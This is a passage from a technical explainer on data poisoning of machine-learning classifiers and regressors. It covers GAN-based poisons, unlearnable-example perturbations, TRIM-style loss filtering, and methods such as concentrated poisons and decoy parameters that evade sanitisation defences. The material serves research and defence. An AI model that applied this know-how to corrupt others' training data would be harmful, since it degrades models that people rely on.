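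The attack weakened as the dataset grew. With 20% poison in the two-digit task, the gap between the poisoned and clean classifiers narrowed as the training set increased from 1,000 to 10,000 images. Muñoz-González and colleagues expect large datasets to limit availability attacks more than targeted attacks and backdoors.

They also compared pGAN with a simpler attack that relabels genuine digits, choosing those closest to the average image of the other class so that they are hard to detect. pGAN did more damage and increased only one kind of error, while relabelling increased both.

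### The distance-based outlier detector

The detector in these experiments uses pixels, not the loss. For each label, the defender collects 500 trusted images. To test a new image, the detector draws 20 of the trusted images with the same label and measures the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels) from the new image to the five nearest ones. The defender sets the threshold so that 95% of genuine images pass.

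The detector rejected about 5% of genuine images, as intended, but a smaller share of the poisons whenever α was 0.1 or above. The same happened with a stricter threshold that rejected 10% of genuine images. Filtering therefore slightly increased the proportion of poisons in the data. Muñoz-González and colleagues explain that the generator avoids rare kinds of images, so its 5s are more typical than many real ones.

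However, the detector also rejected few poisons at α = 0, when the discriminator has no influence on the generator. This is probably because 3s and 5s share most of their pixels, so even an obvious 3 lies close to genuine 5s. This pair of digits is therefore a weak test of whether the discriminator helps poisons evade detection.

A synthetic experiment shows its effect more clearly. Muñoz-González and colleagues drew points from two overlapping clusters in a plane and attacked a linear classifier. The generator placed its poisoning points far from the cluster whose label they carried at α = 0, and where the clusters overlap at α = 0.2. Adding eight poisoning points to 40 genuine ones shifted the classifier's boundary strongly at α = 0, but much less once the discriminator influenced the generator's training.

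### Testing pGAN against a high-loss filter

A distance detector compares an image with other images, while a loss check compares a classifier's prediction for the image with its label. An image that is clearly a 3 but labeled 5 can pass the distance detector and still have a very high loss. Muñoz-González and colleagues don't report losses for their poisoned images, so their results don't show whether a high-loss filter would find them.

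Lu and colleagues ran that test with the same 3% high-loss filter they used on their own generator. They took the filter from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), which also describes attacks built to pass it. It made almost no difference to pGAN:

| Victim model on MNIST | Accuracy drop from pGAN, no filter | With the high-loss filter |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.52 points | 2.49 points |
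| Three-layer network | 1.09 points | 1.07 points |
| Convolutional network | 0.74 points | 0.73 points |

The filter recovered only 0.01 to 0.03 percentage points of accuracy, or one to three of the 10,000 test images, so most of the harmful poisons evidently stayed in the training data. But Lu and colleagues don't report the filter's recall (the share of poisons it removed), the α they used, or when in training they measured the losses.

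Memorisation could explain the result for the neural networks if the losses came from the end of training, but not the result for logistic regression. A more likely explanation there is that misclassified clean digits fill the quota of 3% instead of the poison. Without any poison, logistic regression misclassifies 7.65% of the test digits. If its error rate on the training digits is similar, it misclassifies more than twice as many clean digits as are needed to fill the quota. A poisoned digit halfway between a 3 and a 5 has a loss of 1.2 if the model gives its label a probability of 0.3. That loss is high for a clean digit, but many misclassified clean digits have a higher one.

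*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports something similar for photographs. One of its attacks uses a GAN to blend images while keeping labels that look right to a person. When a previously trained model ranked the training images by loss, most of those at the top were clean.

### De-Pois

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*, turned GANs to the defender's use. They describe De-Pois as comparing the predictions of a "mimic model" with those of the target model, which would make it a relative of the loss check. The procedure itself never queries the target:

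1. Take a small set of trusted data, usually 20% of the dataset, and train a GAN on it to generate more examples, until the enlarged set is as big as the original dataset.
2. Train a second GAN on the enlarged set and keep its discriminator, which receives an image and its label and outputs a score. This discriminator is the mimic model.
3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the scores on the enlarged set, and flag any example that scores more than 1.96 standard deviations below the mean.

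On CIFAR-10 the mean was −0.573 and the standard deviation 0.211, so the threshold was −0.986. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, this threshold flags 2.5% of clean images.

Chen and colleagues report average accuracy and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.9 across four kinds of attack. The results were worse against pGAN on CIFAR-10 with α at 0.5, where accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.83 and F1 from 0.68 to 0.72 as the trusted share grew from 5% to 30%. An older defence that removes points far from the centre of their class had lower accuracy, about 0.63, but an equal or slightly higher F1.

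With 20% trusted data, De-Pois had an accuracy of 0.783, a recall of 0.711 and an F1 of 0.703. If recall here means the share of poisons flagged, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 18%, far above the 2.5% that the threshold should allow. Chen and colleagues note that a higher α makes pGAN harder to detect.

They also tested De-Pois on the 2017 attack, but only on the direct gradient method. De-Pois beat the older defence there by 13% in accuracy and 10% in F1 on average.

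De-Pois needs trusted data and much more computation than a loss check does. When the trusted share fell from 5% to 0.5%, its accuracy and F1 dropped from about 90% to 70% on average across three other attacks. Its two GANs took about 1,200 seconds to train per 500 CIFAR-10 images on a consumer graphics card. If training time scales proportionally, the full training set would take more than a day, although scoring 1,000 images afterwards takes only a tenth of a second. An attacker who knows the defence can also follow the gradient of its discriminator. Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq (2022) used this method in *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense* and sharply reduced the defence's accuracy on MNIST.

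### Later uses of GANs in detection

pGAN's own discriminator could serve as a detector. Because the generator also pursues damage, its images never fully match genuine ones, and Muñoz-González and colleagues expect the discriminator to stay more than 50% accurate. *Counter-adversarial training data distribution validation* (2026) builds on this idea. It trains a generator to avoid detection and cause the largest prediction error, as pGAN does, and uses the jointly trained discriminator to validate incoming data.

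Smutny (2025) trained a separate discriminator for each MNIST digit, using 1,000 clean images of that digit. The discriminator for 0 clearly separated real 0s from other digits labelled 0, but the one for 4 scored 1s and 9s higher than real 4s. On digits with added perturbations, the discriminators detected every poison once the perturbation size reached 0.2 to 0.3. However, Smutny set the threshold at the average score of clean images, so roughly half of all clean images would fall below it. He did not test pGAN, whose poisons resemble the neighbouring digits that his discriminators separated least well.

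*PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) cleans images instead of flagging them. An encoder rebuilds every training image from a codebook of 512 learned patterns, which discards fine perturbations, and a GAN discriminator keeps the rebuilt images sharp. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the success rate of two clean-label attacks fell to 0%, while accuracy on clean images stayed above 91%. The method needs no trusted data because the network trains on the poisoned dataset. It would probably help less against pGAN, because rebuilding a digit that is halfway between a 3 and a 5 doesn't make it less ambiguous.

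In federated learning, many clients train on private data and send only their model weights to a server, so the server can't compute the loss of any training example. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents VagueGAN, an attack for this setting. VagueGAN has no classifier, and poisons the training data with noisy images from a deliberately weakened GAN. A factor κ between 0 and 1 plays a role similar to α in pGAN. Higher values make the images noisier and easier to notice. The paper's defence compares the clients' models over successive rounds, because models trained on GAN output are unusually consistent.

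## DeepConfuse: perturbing the whole training set

The 2017 autoencoder and pGAN each produce a limited number of poisoned images, with labels that the attacker chooses. DeepConfuse, the availability attack that Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) presented in *Learning to Confuse*, makes a small change to every image in the training set and leaves every label correct. The attack is meant for a data owner who agrees to release data, for example for peer assessment, but doesn't want the recipient to train a good model on it. The "attacker" here owns the data, and the "victim" is whoever trains on it.

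### The constrained objective

The generator g, with weights ξ, is an encoder-decoder with the same general shape as the 2017 autoencoder. Its output is a perturbation, which the attacker adds to the image. For images x with labels y and a classifier f with weights θ, the attacker solves this problem:

choose ξ to maximise Σ L(f(x; θ*), y), where θ* is the θ that minimises Σ L(f(x + g(x; ξ); θ), y)

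The victim trains on the perturbed images, and the attacker wants the resulting classifier to perform as badly as possible on clean images. No pixel may change by more than ε. The generator's last layer enforces this limit by multiplying the output of a tanh function, which lies between −1 and 1, by ε.

Feng and colleagues set the perturbation limit ε to 0.032 for CIFAR-10, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. This is about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file and is hard for people to see. They allowed 0.1 for ImageNet photographs and 0.3 for MNIST. On MNIST, test accuracy dropped suddenly only once ε exceeded 0.15, half the limit.

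### Differentiating through the victim's update

The attacker trains the generator against an imaginary victim, in repeated trials:

1. Start a new classifier with random weights and train it on perturbed images, keeping the generator fixed. Before each step, save the current weights and the batch of images. The saved list is the training trajectory.
2. Return to the start of the list. For each entry, load the saved weights θ and compute one training step on the perturbed batch, which gives new weights θ′. This is the pseudo-update.
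3. Measure the loss of θ′ on clean images, compute its gradient with respect to the generator's weights, and adjust the generator to raise that loss. Then discard θ′ and move to the next entry.

The gradient runs from the clean loss to θ′, then to the perturbed images, and then to the generator, so it includes the mixed second derivative. The gradient used to train the 2017 autoencoder lacked this term.

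The one-weight model from the 2017 attack shows which perturbations this gradient favors. The clean point again has input 1 and target 1, and the saved weight is 0.8. A step of size 0.1 on the clean point moves the weight to 0.82 and leaves a clean loss of 0.0162. If the generator adds 0.1 to the input, the model predicts 0.88 instead of 0.8, so its error is smaller and the weight moves only to 0.8132. This leaves a higher clean loss of 0.0174, but the perturbation also lowers the training example's own loss before the step, from 0.02 to 0.0072. The more harmful poison therefore has the lower loss when the target is right, unlike in the 2017 example, where the target was wrong and the more harmful poison had the higher loss.

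Feng and colleagues first tried alternating between one update of the classifier and one of the generator, but neither network converged. They don't analyse why, but a likely reason is that the classifier then trains on each batch with perturbations from a different version of the generator, so its weights don't result from training on a single dataset, whereas a real victim's would. The generator also has to improve against a classifier that changes after every generator update. Their remedy resembles a technique from reinforcement learning in which a network learns from a copy of itself that stays fixed for a while.

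Saving the whole trajectory takes a lot of memory. In a version that uses less memory, the attacker updates a copy of the generator during the classifier's training, while the original keeps supplying the perturbations. At the end of the trial, the copy replaces the original. Both versions account for only the next step from each point on the trajectory, so, like the 2017 direct method, they leave out the effect of later steps.

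### Damage and transfer to other models

Feng and colleagues ran 500 trials to train each generator, then trained new classifiers on the perturbed data and tested them on clean images. They repeated each experiment ten times:

| Dataset | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after training on perturbed data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.32% | 0.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.28% | 28.77% |
| ImageNet, two classes | 88.5% | 54.2% |

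The ImageNet task was to tell bulbuls (a kind of songbird) from jellyfish, so guessing would score 50%. Its test set had only 100 images, and the result varied by 11 points between runs. The MNIST result of 0.25% is far below guessing, so the network could still tell digits apart but labeled them incorrectly. The attacker can also choose which wrong label each digit gets. In a variant designed to make the network classify each digit as the next one up, 79.7% of test digits received the intended wrong label.

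The perturbations also worked on models the attacker hadn't trained against. On MNIST, they sharply reduced the accuracy of wider and narrower networks, a support vector machine and a random forest, which doesn't learn by gradients. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they transferred to three standard families of image networks. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, reran the attack on ResNet-18, a stronger network, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.56% to 31.10%. They estimated that preparing DeepConfuse takes five to seven days on one graphics processor, even for simple datasets.

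### The perturbation as a shortcut

Feng and colleagues tested what the victim had learned by giving it only the perturbations that the generator produced for unseen test images. The victim predicted the correct class for 95.15% of the MNIST perturbations, 93.00% of the ImageNet ones and 72.98% of the CIFAR-10 ones. The generator receives the image but not its label, so it must have learned to recognise the class and encode it in the perturbation. The victim learned to classify images mostly by these perturbations rather than by the images' own content.

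Researchers call this shortcut learning, where a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In a well-known natural case, a network recognises cows by the grass behind them. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested how simple the artificial shortcuts are by training a linear model on CIFAR-10 perturbations alone. The model fitted 100% of DeepConfuse's perturbations, compared with 49.9% of clean images.

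Shortcuts can also be made without gradients. One method draws random points in clusters, one cluster per class, turns the points into faint patterns and adds these to the images. The patterns did as much damage as the optimised attacks, and took seconds to generate for ImageNet instead of dozens of hours. So an attacker who can alter the whole training set doesn't need to solve the bilevel problem. Any faint pattern that is easy to learn and matches the labels may be enough.

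### Training loss when every image is perturbed

Such a dataset defeats an ordinary loss filter because the victim fits it very well. If the one-weight model trains to convergence on the perturbed input of 1.1, its weight settles at 0.909, which gives a training loss of zero but a clean loss of 0.004. Fowl and colleagues measured the same gap between perturbed and clean data on real networks, using their own attack. ResNet-18 correctly classified 99.99% of the perturbed training images but only 6.16% of the same images without the perturbation.

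The training set also has no clean images to compare with, so a filter that removes the 3% of examples with the highest loss keeps 97% of the perturbed images. A filter that removes low-loss examples has the same problem.

Setting aside part of the delivered data for validation doesn't reveal the poisoning, because those images are perturbed too. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) tried this with five attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*. Accuracy was at least 99.98% on perturbed validation images but between 10% and 15% on clean images. A defender with even a few hundred clean images from another source would notice the damage. The accuracy check in the 2017 loss monitor would catch it too, if something other than high loss triggered the check.

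### Error-minimising noise and adversarial poisons

Two later attacks push the training loss in opposite directions. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) lower it. They train a network for a few steps, adjust the noise on each image to reduce the network's loss on it, and repeat until the network makes almost no errors. They reasoned that an example with nearly zero loss produces almost no gradient, so a network has nothing to learn from it. This error-minimising noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.77% to 19.93%.

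This reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because a new victim model starts with random weights, and its loss on ten classes is about 2.3 whether or not an image contains noise. The loss becomes small only after the model has learned to classify images by their noise, as the shortcut account says.

Fowl and colleagues instead changed each image, within the same limit of 8/255, to maximize the loss of a network already trained on clean data. Attackers normally use such images, called adversarial examples, to fool trained models. Fowl and colleagues used them as training data with their original labels, which lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 6.25%.

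The attack works because a dog photograph altered in this way contains faint features that networks associate with another class, such as cats. A victim network trained on it with the label "dog" learns to associate cat features with that label, and then classifies real cats as dogs. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled the images with the clean network's predictions, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. The poisons therefore act as mislabelled data when a network trains on them, even though their labels look right to a person.

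A model trained on clean data could therefore detect the poisoned images by their high loss. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) report that four networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 misclassified between 84.6% and 95.7% of adversarial poisons. A misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so a filter with that threshold would catch at least 84.6% of the poisons. It would also flag at least about 5% of clean images, the share that such networks misclassify. But a defender who already has a good model of the same classes needs the data less. The method also offers little protection against error-minimising noise, whose objective doesn't reward high loss under any model.

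The difference between the two attacks largely disappears during the victim's own training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained on 25 perturbed versions of CIFAR-10, and the average training loss fell below 0.5 within ten epochs for nearly 85% of these versions. Networks whose loss fell faster reached a lower peak test accuracy. With the group's version of the adversarial poisons, accuracy on clean images ended at 8.15%. It had peaked at 57.3% at epoch 8, before the network had fully learned the shortcut, so a victim with clean validation images could stop training at that point.

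Like DeepConfuse, both methods are meant to protect data. Huang, Ma and colleagues added noise to the photographs of 50 people in a face-recognition dataset of more than 10,000. A model trained on the dataset recognised clean photographs of those 50 people only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else.

### Datasets that are only partly perturbed

If some of the images are clean, a loss check can again compare perturbed images with clean ones, but the attack also does much less harm. Feng and colleagues varied the share of images that DeepConfuse perturbed and plotted the results alongside those for randomly changed labels. Later studies of related attacks compare training on the mixed dataset with training on its clean part alone, which shows whether the perturbed images do harm or are merely useless.

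Huang, Ma and colleagues added error-minimising noise to 80% of CIFAR-10 and measured 86.85% accuracy, compared with 84.30% when training on the clean 20% alone. Fowl and colleagues found 88.23% and 87.90% with their adversarial poisons. In *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024) tested eight attacks, also with 80% of the images perturbed, and measured between 85.70% and 88.11%, but only 77.36% for the clean 20% alone. All three studies used about 10,000 clean images, so the gap in the last one may come mostly from a weakly trained baseline. In all three, the model was at least as accurate with the perturbed images as without them.

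*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) describes an exception. Training on the clean half of CIFAR-10 gave 91.16% accuracy, and adding a perturbed half lowered it to 69.68%, so a trainer facing this attack would gain a lot from finding the perturbed images.

Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, look for individual perturbed images by how early a network learns them. They train a network briefly on half of a mixed dataset and test it on the other half. The network tends to classify the perturbed images correctly and many clean ones incorrectly, because the shortcut the perturbations provide is quicker to learn. They move the misclassified images into extra classes, such as "clean cat" beside "cat", and repeat the process so that later networks separate the two groups better. The method uses early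 accuracy as a low-loss filter uses early loss, and backdoor triggers can be detected the same way.

Yu, Zheng and colleagues report the average of the two error rates, which is 50% for random guessing. The average error was 7.9% when 40% of the images carried error-minimising noise, and 11.4% when 20% did. Three other attacks were much harder to detect at 20%, with errors between 40% and 49%. The network is less likely to learn the shortcut first when few images are perturbed.

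### Detectors for whole datasets

Zhu and colleagues test the whole dataset by training a very simple network on it, and flag the dataset if training accuracy exceeds 70%. A two-layer network fits only 57.33% of clean CIFAR-10, but at least 97.52% of each of the six perturbed versions. A network that fits nearly all of its training data also has a low loss, so this is in effect a check for low loss relative to other datasets.

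However, the threshold depends on the task. Logistic regression classifies more than 92% of clean MNIST digits correctly, so a linear version of the test would flag clean MNIST as poisoned. Zhu and colleagues estimated false positives from only three clean datasets, all hard for simple networks.

Their second test adds or subtracts half the brightness range from every training image, which degrades the image content but preserves the shortcut. They then train a network on the shifted images and test it on unshifted ones. With subtraction, accuracy was 49.08% on clean CIFAR-10 and at least 97.85% on the same six perturbed versions. On partly perturbed data, the test detected all five attacks they tried when at least 60% of the images were perturbed, but only two at 40%.

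The linear test misses some perturbations. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) fitted logistic regression to perturbed CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 98.99% on DeepConfuse but 48.75% on autoregressive noise, in which a fixed rule computes each value from its neighbours. That is close to the 48.04% for clean images. The brightness test of Zhu and colleagues does detect autoregressive noise, with at least 90.96% accuracy.

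### Training on perturbed data anyway

A trainer can also try to destroy the shortcut without detecting it. In adversarial training, the trainer changes each image at every step to raise the network's loss, which makes faint patterns unreliable. Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained a network this way on CIFAR-10 data perturbed by DeepConfuse and reached 84.91%, about the same as with clean data. The method takes a lot of compute and also lowers accuracy on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% on ImageNet.

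Attackers have adapted with noise that minimises the loss of adversarial training itself, as *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) describes. In Hapuarachchi and Xiong's test, this noise held accuracy to 51.09%, and an attack that changes the same single pixel in every image of a class held it to 12.20%. But Huang, Styborski and colleagues found that converting images to greyscale and compressing them restored accuracy to 80.04% and 72.14% against these two attacks.

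Their own attack blurs each class with a different filter and then restores the images imperfectly. They tried seven ways of training on the resulting data, and the best reached 43.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Against seven of the eight older attacks they compared, at least one way of training reached 85% or more. The new attack doesn't keep to the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel, so part of its strength may come from larger changes to the images.

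Most of these experiments train networks from random weights, but many people start from a pretrained network. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, loaded pretrained weights and kept the first two of four blocks of layers fixed. Accuracy rose from 18.47% to 64.93% on data with error-minimising noise, and from 13.91% to 79.27% with autoregressive noise. They argue that the fixed layers respond to natural shapes and textures and pass on little of the noise. They also propose a perturbation that imitates natural features to get through those layers. But data owners have to choose such a perturbation before they publish and can't update copies already downloaded, while a trainer can wait for a better defence.

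## Linear models: removing high-loss points and attacks that keep loss low

A linear model can't memorise single outliers the way a deep network can, so a poison that contradicts the clean data usually keeps a noticeable loss after training. The defender can therefore train the model, remove the examples it fits worst, and retrain. In 2018 one group of researchers reported that this undid almost all the damage from gradient-based poisons, and another group showed how to build poisons that evade this defence.

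### TRIM

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, proposed a filter called TRIM for linear regression, in which the model predicts a number, such as a house price, instead of a class. The residual is the difference between the true number and the prediction. The loss is the squared residual, and its average over a dataset is the mean squared error (MSE). The defender has N examples, believes that n of them are clean, and proceeds as follows:

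1. Pick n examples at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residuals of all N examples under this model, and keep the n examples with the smallest squared residuals.
3. Fit the model again, to the kept examples only.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss on the kept examples stops falling.

An example that TRIM drops in one round can return in the next, because step 2 always selects from the whole dataset. The procedure always stops, because the loss on the kept examples never rises between rounds and there are only finitely many subsets. In the experiments, it took at most a few dozen rounds.

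### Two small fits

A model predicts y = wx, a straight line through the origin with slope w, and its training data are four clean points, (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The best slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x². For the clean points this is 30/30 = 1, and the line passes through all four.

A poison at (4, 0) adds 16 to the lower sum and nothing to the upper one, so the slope falls to 30/46 = 0.65. A poison at (10, 0) adds 100 to the lower sum, and the slope falls to 30/130 = 0.23. The squared residuals after each fit are:

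| Point | With poison (4, 0) | With poison (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| (2, 2) | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| (3, 3) | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| (4, 4) | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| Poison | 6.8 | 5.3 |

The poison at (4, 0) has by far the largest loss. A filter that removes the point with the largest loss removes the poison, and the slope returns to 1.

With the poison at (10, 0), the clean point (4, 4) has the highest loss. The filter removes it, and the slope drops further, to 14/114 ≈ 0.12. Another round doesn't help, because (4, 4) now has a loss of 12.3 and the poison only 1.5, so the filter removes the same clean point again and stops.

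The poison at (10, 0) lies further from the clean line, but it pulls the line much closer to itself. Fitting the line removes a share of the poison's original error, called the point's leverage, which equals its x² divided by the sum of all x². The leverage is 16/46, or 35%, for the poison at (4, 0), and 100/130, or 77%, for the one at (10, 0). An attacker who can choose extreme inputs can therefore do more damage with a lower loss on the poison.

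TRIM can still remove the poison if its random starting subset omits it, as one of the five possible four-point subsets does. From that start the slope is 1, the poison at (10, 0) has a squared residual of 100, and TRIM excludes it permanently. The other four starts all end at a slope of 0.12. A defender who tried several starts could identify the correct fit because its four kept points have a total loss of 0, compared with 12.3 for the wrong fit.

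On larger datasets, TRIM is much less likely to start from a subset with no poisons. With 96 clean examples and four poisons, only one of the 3,921,225 possible starting subsets leaves out all four. TRIM may still succeed from a subset that includes some poisons, as long as they don't shift the model too far.

### The guarantee

Jagielski and colleagues proved a bound on the damage that holds for any poison, but it applies to an ideal version of TRIM. The ideal version chooses the weights and the n kept examples together so that the loss is as low as possible over all subsets. Let α be the number of poisons per clean example, which must be below 1. Then there is a set of at least (1 − α)n clean examples on which

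MSE of the ideal fit ≤ 1/(1 − α) × training loss of a model fitted to the clean data alone

For α = 0.2 the factor is 1.25. The proof uses the fact that the ideal version could have chosen the n clean examples, so the subset it does choose has a loss no higher than theirs. At most αn examples in that subset are poisons, so at least (1 − α)n are clean. The total error on these clean examples can't exceed the total on the whole subset, and averaging it over (1 − α)n examples instead of n gives the factor of 1/(1 − α).

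In the small example, α is 1/4 and the clean loss is 0, so the ideal fit must pass exactly through at least three of the four clean points. The line with slope 0.12 passes through none of them. TRIM found a local minimum, a subset that no single round can improve, but the guarantee covers only the global minimum. No known efficient method always finds the global minimum, and real datasets have too many subsets to try them all.

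The bound also does not cover the remaining αn clean examples. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on most of the clean data should be close to the error on all of it. That would hold if the examples were selected at random, but the ideal fit selects the examples it fits well, so it may do worst on the ones it leaves out.

### TRIM against gradient-based attacks

Jagielski and colleagues ran their experiments on 1,400 records from each of three datasets: doses of the blood thinner Warfarin, interest rates on peer-to-peer loans, and house prices. Poisons made up between 4% and 20% of the training data. The attacker could choose both the features and the target of each poison, but all values had to lie between 0 and 1, the range of the clean data after scaling. This limit rules out a poison as extreme as the point (10, 0) from the small example.

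For linear regression, an attacker can compute the gradient of the bilevel problem exactly. The baseline attack starts from clean records, replaces each target y with 1 − y and then improves the features by gradient steps. The stronger attack, OptP, is the best of several variants for each dataset and model, and in most cases it also adjusts the target by gradient. In ordinary least squares, this gradient pushes the target away from the clean model's prediction, which does more damage but also makes the poison fit the clean data worse. Similarly, in the 2017 attack, the error on a poison determined both its loss and its effect.

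OptP raised the MSE to up to 155.7 times that of the unpoisoned model and up to 6.83 times that of the baseline attack. With 20% poison in the Warfarin data, it changed the median patient's predicted dose by 139% under LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights.

TRIM removed almost all of this damage. Its MSE was within 1% of the unpoisoned model's for LASSO and for ridge regression, which uses a different penalty, except for LASSO on house prices, where it was 6.42% lower. Older methods from robust statistics did much worse. Huber regression, which limits the influence of large residuals, made the error of poisoned ridge models 3.28 times as high. RANSAC, which fits random subsets and looks for one that leaves few outliers, reduced the error but left it 4.66 times as high as without poison. TRIM was also the fastest defence, taking 0.02 seconds on the house prices.

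These results show that TRIM works against poisons that weren't designed to evade it. OptP maximises damage, and its objective has no term for the poison's own loss. In the experiments, TRIM also had the exact number of poisons, which a real defender wouldn't know.

### Guessing how much to remove

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) measured how much TRIM depends on that number. They poisoned the same three datasets at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. Test error was lowest when the guess was right. A guess that was too low left poisoned records in the training set, and one that was too high removed clean records that the model needed.

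Their attack, Flip, uses no gradients and needs no knowledge of the model. The attacker takes records from a similar dataset, selects those whose targets are nearest to one end of the allowed range, and moves the targets to the opposite end, leaving the features unchanged. Averaged over 26 datasets, a poisoning rate of 4% doubled the MSE of most models they tried.

Their remedy, iTrim, estimates the share of poison from the training loss:

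1. Run TRIM with a series of increasing guesses, starting from zero.
2. After each run, fit the model to the kept examples and record its training loss.
3. Choose the first guess at which the loss has changed by less than a small threshold since the previous guess.

On Warfarin data with 4% poison, the training loss fell by several orders of magnitude as the guess rose to 4%, where the last poisons were removed, and hardly fell after that. Because the rule compares each guess with the one before, it stops one step after that point and removes slightly more data than necessary.

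To imitate a cautious defender, Müller and colleagues set both TRIM's expected share of poison and iTrim's maximum share to 14%. Both defences reduced the damage, but iTrim did consistently better, especially when the true share was far below 14%. On the Warfarin data, 2% of Flip poison raised the median error across seven models from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim brought it back to 8.51. Each contributor to that dataset supplied 1.7% of it on average, so a single contributor could have added about this much poison.

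The kink appears only if the poisons have much higher losses than the clean data. In the small example with the poison at (4, 0), removing one point lowers the total loss from 10.4 to 0, so removing more can't lower it. With the poison at (10, 0), removing one point lowers the total from 23.1 to 12.3, with no sign that the poison has gone. Flip produces high-loss poisons, which are easy to detect, because it moves each target as far as possible from its true value. Huber regression had failed against OptP, but on the Warfarin data its error under Flip was 8.46 without any filter, compared with 8.40 on clean data.

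Müller and colleagues also tested nonlinear models. The earlier statistical attack by Jagielski and colleagues places poisons at extreme combinations of features. With 10% poison, it raised a neural network's MSE only from 0.051 to 0.055. Few clean records lie near those extremes, so the network could fit the poisons there and the clean data elsewhere, whereas a linear model has to use the same weights for both.

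### The loss defence

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018, journal version 2021), Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang asked whether an attacker who expects a filter can get past it. They studied availability attacks on linear classifiers, mostly support vector machines (SVMs) that sort texts into two classes.

An SVM computes a score for each text by multiplying its features by the weights and adding up the results. With labels y of +1 and −1, its hinge loss is

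ℓ = max(0, 1 − y × score)

The loss is zero if the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and it grows steadily as the score moves in the wrong direction.

In what Koh and colleagues call the loss defence, the defender first trains a model on the whole dataset, including any poison. The defender then computes each example's loss under this model, discards the 5% of examples with the highest loss in each class, and trains the final model on the rest. This resembles a single round of TRIM that starts from all the data, except that it removes a fixed share of each class instead of relying on a known number of poisoned points.

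The filter's removal quota applies to each class separately, so it can be too small to remove all the poison, even though the attacker could add poison equal to only 3% of the clean data. Suppose the dataset has 500 clean examples in each class and all 30 poisons carry the same label. That class then has 530 examples, and the filter removes 26 or 27 of them, so at least three poisons remain even if the poisons have the highest losses. Three poisons would normally do little harm, and the attacks in the paper rely on a much larger weakness in the defence.

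The loss defence computes losses with a model that has already trained on the poison. If a poison has changed that model enough, it will have a normal loss, as the poison at (10, 0) did in the small example. The 2017 loss monitor avoided this problem by measuring the loss on each example before the network trained on it. Koh and colleagues keep the poisons' losses low in two ways, by concentrating the poisons and by limiting their loss directly.

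### Concentrated poisons

Adding a second copy of the poison (4, 0) to the four clean points lowers the slope from 0.65 to 30/62 = 0.48. The squared residual of each copy is now 3.7, down from 6.8 with one copy, and the squared residual of the clean point (4, 4) has risen from 1.9 to 4.3. A filter that removes the two points with the highest loss therefore removes (4, 4) and only one of the poisons, and refitting to the remaining points gives a slope of 0.47.

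A single outlier adds little to a model's total loss, so it has little effect on the fit. When several poisoned points are in the same place, any change that fits one of them fits them all, so the total loss falls by more. The attacker didn't need an input outside the range of the clean data this time, but two of the six points were poisoned, which is a far larger share than 3%.

Concentration also defeats detectors that measure the distance from each example to its nearest neighbours, since each poison has other poisons beside it.

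Koh and colleagues proved that, for some models, an attacker loses nothing by putting all the poisons in so few places. The theorem assumes that the defender discards every point outside a fixed permitted region and then trains a two-class SVM or logistic regression by minimising the average loss, with or without a penalty on large weights. Each class's permitted region must be convex, which means that the straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it. Under these conditions, if some set of poisons produces a certain model, then poisons at only two distinct points, one in each class, can produce the same model. The attacker needs no more poisons in total, though the exact solution may require a fractional number of copies.

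With the hinge loss, each poison with a positive loss contributes its label y times its features to the weight update. Ten such poisons of the same class therefore have the same combined effect as ten copies of their average. The average lies in the permitted region because the region is convex, and it still has a positive loss under the same model. Poisons with zero loss don't affect the weights, so the attacker can leave them out, unless they lie exactly at the point where the loss reaches zero.

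In practice, the defender computes the permitted region from data that include the poison, so the region changes with the attack. Koh and colleagues expect this to help the attacker, since moving the poisoned points together tends to make them look more normal. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little noise to each copy. The attack needs more points when there are more than two classes. An SVM with k classes requires k(k − 1) points, which is 90 for ten digits.

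### Decoy parameters

Concentrating the poisons usually lowers their loss, but it doesn't guarantee that the loss will be low enough to avoid removal. The attacker can't easily add this as a condition, because the defender computes the loss under a model that depends on the poisons, which the attacker hasn't chosen yet.

Koh and colleagues get around this by choosing the model first. They call its weights decoy parameters, and their method works as follows:

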